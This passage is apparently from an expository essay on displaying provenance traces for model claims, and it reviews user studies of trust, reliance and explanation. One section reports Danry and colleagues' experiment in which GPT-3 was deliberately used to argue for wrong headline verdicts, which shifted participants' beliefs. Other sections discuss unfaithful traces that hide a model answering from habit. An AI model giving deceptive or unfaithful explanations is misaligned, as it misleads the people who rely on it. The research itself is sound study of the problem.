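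In *Co-FactChecker* (2026), an expert can correct a mistake by deleting or overwriting part of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from the edited version. If the expert points out the mistake in a follow-up message instead, the mistaken text stays in the prompt and can keep influencing the model. The paper argues mathematically that editing works better than dialogue, partly on the premise that reasoning models rarely retract what they have written.

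Editing can also lose facts. *Deep Interaction* (2026) reruns the model with only the question and the edited reasoning, on the assumption that the reasoning already contains everything important from the earlier conversation. Suppose the user mentioned the express desk in an earlier message, but the reasoning refers only to the certificate. If a reader deletes the certificate, the model may answer "late", although the user's facts still imply same-day clearance.

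All four systems change the written reasoning, but a provenance trace also needs a way to change the facts. Overwriting the arrival date in the reasoning tests whether the model follows its written steps, while changing the crossing time in the prompt tests whether the answer depends on F2. A display should offer these as separate controls, because the model's answer can change after one edit but not the other.

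### The cargo on screen

For the cargo, the display could start with one line: "In time. Delivery on 13 March, deadline 14 March, one day to spare." Opening it would show the links below. Suppose the model answered "in time" in all 30 runs with the original facts, and a developer then tested some changes with 30 runs each. (The results are invented for this example.)

| Link | What it records | How someone established it | What overturns "in time" |
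|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 → arrival on 13 March | Support | Adding the dates | Departure on 5 March or later, or a crossing of 12 days or more |
| F4 or F5 → same-day clearance | Support | Applying the customs rule | Losing both |
| Arrival, clearance and F3 → in time | Support | Comparing delivery with the deadline | A deadline of 12 March or earlier |
| F1 → model's answer | Tested influence | Departure on 5 March: "late" in 29 runs | Confirmed for 5 March |
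| F3 → model's answer | Tested influence | Deadline of 12 March: "late" in 30 runs | Confirmed for 12 March |
| F4 and F5 → model's answer | Tested influence | One removed: "in time" in 30 runs, whichever it was. Both removed: "late" in 28 | Confirmed for removing both |
| F2 → model's answer | Prediction, not run | The model predicts "late" for 12 days | Unknown until someone runs it |

The support links pass through the intermediate conclusions, but the influence links go straight from a fact to the answer. The reruns changed the prompt and recorded the result, so they provide no evidence that the model worked out an arrival date as an intermediate step.

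F4 and F5 should share a box labelled "either is enough". If each had its own line reading "removing this changes nothing", a reader could conclude that neither matters. When someone switches off the certificate, the box should change to "express desk only", since the claim now depends on the express desk. The display shouldn't name the certificate as the fact the model used, because removing facts can't establish which one it used. If the model's reasoning mentions only the certificate, the display can report this as the model's own account.

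The prediction for F2 should look different from the tested links, such as by using a dashed line, and should have a button to test it. If a reader changes the crossing time to 12 days, the calculation can switch to "late" immediately. The model's answer should keep the label "given for a 10-day crossing" until the new runs finish. Otherwise the reader will see the old answer beside the new fact and mistake it for the new result.

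If the model answers from habit, the new runs will give "in time" while the calculation gives "late", and the display should show both answers. Replacing the model's answer with the calculated one would help someone waiting for the cargo, but it would hide the fault from anyone deciding whether to trust the model with the next cargo.

### Reports with hundreds of claims

One screen can show seven links, but not all the links in a long report. Testing them all would take a developer 45,000 runs if the report had 300 claims, with five facts for each claim and 30 runs for each change. Most links in a long report will therefore record support or an untested prediction.

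*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in chains of thought with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. Its system, ReasonDiag, places the steps along a line and draws red arcs from suspected errors to the later steps that rely on them. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries, and readers can filter steps by type or importance. Sixteen users rated the system 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But when one step influenced many others, the lines obscured the structure, and one user found it "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

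Showing only weak links would shorten the display, but this depends on how well a program can find them. ReasonDiag detected 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a report with 300 claims, 20 of them wrong, would show the reader about 52 claims, of which 16 would be real errors and 36 false alarms. The other four errors would stay hidden. Checking 52 claims is still much less work than checking all 300. However, ReasonDiag also puts a red outline around every step that relies on a flagged one, so a false alarm near the beginning can cast doubt on much of the report.

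Another option is to show only necessary facts. For the cargo, this would leave F1, F2 and F3 and hide the customs documents, although losing both would make the cargo late. A better filter would list the smallest groups of facts whose loss leaves the claim without enough support: F1, F2, F3, and F4 together with F5. In a long report, the display could sort these groups by the number of claims they affect, so that a crossing time that supports 40 claims comes before one that supports a single claim. In *CogInstrument* (2026), where users edit a graph of their reasoning for a plan, one participant used the graph to find a "core bottleneck node" that had too much influence on a complex trip.

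The same study supports showing only what has changed. Participants found it more useful to see how the graph changed from one turn to the next than to reread the conversation. In a report updated weekly, showing only the changes could reduce hundreds of claims to a few. The filter should also include changes that leave the verdicts the same. If the crossing time changes from 10 to 11 days, the cargo is still in time, so a list of changed verdicts would be empty. The display should report that the delivery date has moved to 14 March and that there is no longer a day to spare.

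## Do readers judge claims better with a trace?

Clearly showing people what a claim depends on doesn't guarantee that they will judge it better. Studies measure three outcomes. Trust is what people say about the model, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do with its output, such as adopting its answer or leaving its text unedited. Accuracy is how often their final judgement is right. Suppose a model wrongly tells a shipping clerk that a cargo will arrive on time. If the clerk complains that the model is unreliable but passes its answer on to the customer anyway, trust is low, reliance is high and the judgement is wrong.

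Even perfect reliance on a model, which means accepting its answer exactly when it is right, doesn't guarantee accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people who sort images, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Both get help from a model that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases and Blake in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

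Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. If a person who is right 60% of the time follows a model that is right 99.999% of the time, the choice is sensible even when the model turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when people follow the model in cases where they should expect it to outperform them.

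### PaperTrail: less trust, same editing

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe an interface for asking a language model about scientific papers. It compares the claims in the answer with the claims in the papers:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits the papers into separate claims that a reader could check. For each claim, a program collects similar sentences from the paper as evidence, along with the sentences around them.
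2. When a user asks a question, one model answers it from the papers and another splits the answer into claims and evidence.
3. A program finds the paper claims most similar to the question, and a model selects the most relevant of these.
4. The model pairs claims in the answer with equivalent claims from the papers. The program flags evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported if it differs too much from the evidence in the papers.

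PaperTrail shows the user the relevant paper claims on coloured cards, teal if the answer includes them and red if it omits them. A bar shows how many the answer covers, and clicking a claim in the answer highlights its match. The red cards show information that is missing from traces that list only supporting facts. In the cargo example, a red card could show a notice of a port strike that the answer omitted. But like VeriTrail's paths, PaperTrail's matches come from comparing texts, so they don't show which claims influenced the answer.

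The study's 26 participants were researchers and engineers at NASA. Another 12 people finished it, but the team excluded them for rushing, entering gibberish or reporting that delays had kept them from engaging with the system. Each participant edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against critical reviewers. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and a baseline for the other, in random order. The baseline had the same chat, but clicking a highlighted sentence opened the matching passage from the paper, much like an ordinary citation.

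The team measured trust with a standard questionnaire and reliance by how little people changed the draft:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The count ignores very common words and differences in word endings. An untouched draft scores 1.

| Measure | Baseline | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
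| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| Clicks on sources or claims | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |
| Messages to the model | 3.67 | 4.08 | 0.438 |

Trust fell by about half a point, a small to medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.44), but participants edited no more than before. The paper calls the difference in clicks "marginally significant", which overstates a result with a p-value of 0.137. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a modest change in editing.

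Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. Learning the new interface may have taken attention away from the writing. Participants may have trusted the model less but PaperTrail more, and expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems. Or PaperTrail may have reassured some participants and alarmed others, so that the effects cancelled out.

The participants' comments fit the first reason best. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and one said it made them rely on the AI more and check less. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant found the interface cluttered on a small laptop and could read only "a line or two at a time". Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that people rarely learn whether their corrections improved a text, which gives them little reason to make the effort.

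The fall in trust may also partly reflect annoyance with the interface. People who found PaperTrail less usable also tended to trust the model less (a correlation of 0.73), and the team acknowledges that participants may not have distinguished between usability and trust when they answered the questionnaire.

Nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts, so the study doesn't show whether PaperTrail made anyone more accurate. The reliance score is no substitute for that assessment. If a draft has 150 counted words and the reader corrects "10 days" to "12 days", the score is still above 0.99, even though the edit may have removed the only error. One participant checked the model's answers with several questions and then changed nothing, which counts as full reliance.

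### Explanations and sources pull in different directions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did measure accuracy. Its 308 participants each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response contained either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

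| Theta's response | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. When Theta was right, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised agreement from 78.2% to 82.8% and people's confidence in their answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7.

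Sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with its wrong answers to 68.2%. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

Kim and colleagues point out that the best format depends on the model's accuracy. Based on the figures in the table, if people behaved the same way with a better model, an explanation with sources would beat sources alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Many current models would exceed that on factual questions, so the format with the best average accuracy could also lead more people to accept the remaining errors.

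Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links that models provide.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with such answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The team hadn't planted these contradictions, and only three questions had them, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

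Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses explained, at least somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Some said this was because the responses went step by step, and others because they included sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this interpretation. A provenance trace also has steps and sources, so readers may assume that it, too, shows how the model reached its answer.

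### Arguments for the wrong verdict

The explanations for wrong answers in that experiment were confident but not designed to deceive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) deliberately used GPT-3 to argue for wrong verdicts. Each of the 589 participants in the main analysis rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict, which could be right or wrong, and could revise their rating. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw a reason.

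People changed their ratings more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The team hadn't planned this comparison. It also doesn't establish that deceptive arguments are better, because a reader who already doubts a false headline has little to revise when an honest explanation agrees with that doubt.

The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons is more useful for judging the effect of an explanation. The paper reports that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than wrong verdicts alone, and lowered belief in true ones by 0.72. But both figures are interaction terms, which measure how one effect differs from another. Adding up the published regression coefficients gives the average ratings:

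| Headline | Right verdict | Right verdict with reason | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

A wrong verdict alone moved the average rating of a false headline by 0.71 points and of a true headline by about 1.0. Adding a reason moved both ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. In a parallel test with trivia statements, wrong verdicts had large effects, but adding reasons had no significant further effect.

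For false headlines, deceptive reasons were less persuasive when the conclusion didn't follow from them (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference wasn't significant. Some readers apparently notice gaps in an argument, as they noticed contradictions in Theta's explanations. Noticing gaps wouldn't help them with the model that answers "in time" from habit, because its trace contains a valid argument from true facts.

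### A flip that readers can run

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve a decision only if they make the answer easier to verify. In their main example, a person has to decide whether a maze has a way out. If a model only answers "yes", the person must trust it or solve the maze. But if it also draws a path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. The person can then correct the model's mistakes without solving every maze, so the two together can do better than either alone.

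Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and AI alone, and the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In three others, people with AI help also outperformed both, but showing only the AI's answer and confidence helped just as much. The remaining 21 showed no such gain. Outside the first five results, none of the explanations allowed verification, and most only showed which features had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the pattern fits their argument but isn't an independent test of it.

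PaperTrail's results are also consistent with this argument. Its cards showed readers where to look, but participants didn't have time to read them. The cargo trace's arithmetic is quicker to check, since a reader can add two dates in seconds. The crossing time is quick to check only if the trace links to the ship's timetable.

The same reasoning applies to the line "If the crossing took 12 days, the model would answer 'late'." A reader who can press a button to rerun the model with that value can check whether the line is true. Without that option, the line is one more claim the reader can't easily check.

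An untested claim about what would change a conclusion can be convincing and still be wrong. In CHIVE, the false claims about what would change a model's behaviour are hypotheses that Karvonen and colleagues' investigator thought promising enough to test. The team often found the investigator's explanations compelling, but expected many to be partly wrong and scored models only against the measured results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text to change their own answer. The prompt that produced the most human-like edits didn't always produce the most faithful ones. A reader who picks the most natural-looking "what if" line may therefore pick the wrong one.

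A path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit. Rerunning the model has a similar limit, because it can show that a line in the trace is wrong but can confirm the line only for the value tested. If the model consistently answers "in time" for a 12-day crossing, the line is wrong. If it answers "late", the line is right for 12 days, but the model might also answer "late" for 11.

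Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, but they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. Running flips is a more direct way to learn this.

### Would readers notice an unfaithful trace?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. They used counterfactual simulatability, the test that Mayne and colleagues ran with language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed question, such as "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?" The human study used 50 of GPT-4's answers with seven changed questions each, and people predicted more accurately with the explanations.

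Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it. The gain also depended on how the team had changed the questions, so a single figure can't show how useful explanations are in general.

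The study doesn't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Students in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of layouts looked for mistakes in the mathematics, and Schröppel's participants judged whether answers were right. PaperTrail and the experiments by Kim, Danry and their colleagues also didn't test whether readers can identify an unfaithful explanation, such as a sound argument that misrepresents the model.

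The evidence on confidence is therefore indirect. Added detail lowered trust in PaperTrail but raised confidence in Theta's wrong answers. The baselines may partly explain the difference, since PaperTrail's already had citations and Theta's had only an answer. The kind of detail also differed. PaperTrail marked what an answer had left out, while Theta's explanations usually argued for a single answer, and agreement fell when those explanations contradicted themselves. Detail seems to make readers more cautious when it reveals a fault.

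The trace for the answer the model gave from habit shows no fault, so more detail would probably make readers more confident, even about how the model would treat a 12-day crossing.

An experiment could test this with two models that give the same answer and the same trace, although one uses the dates and the other answers from habit. Readers would predict each model's answer for a 12-day crossing, and half of them would have a button to run that case. Readers without the button would have no way to tell the models apart. The result for the rest would depend on how many pressed the button. That number could be small, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source.
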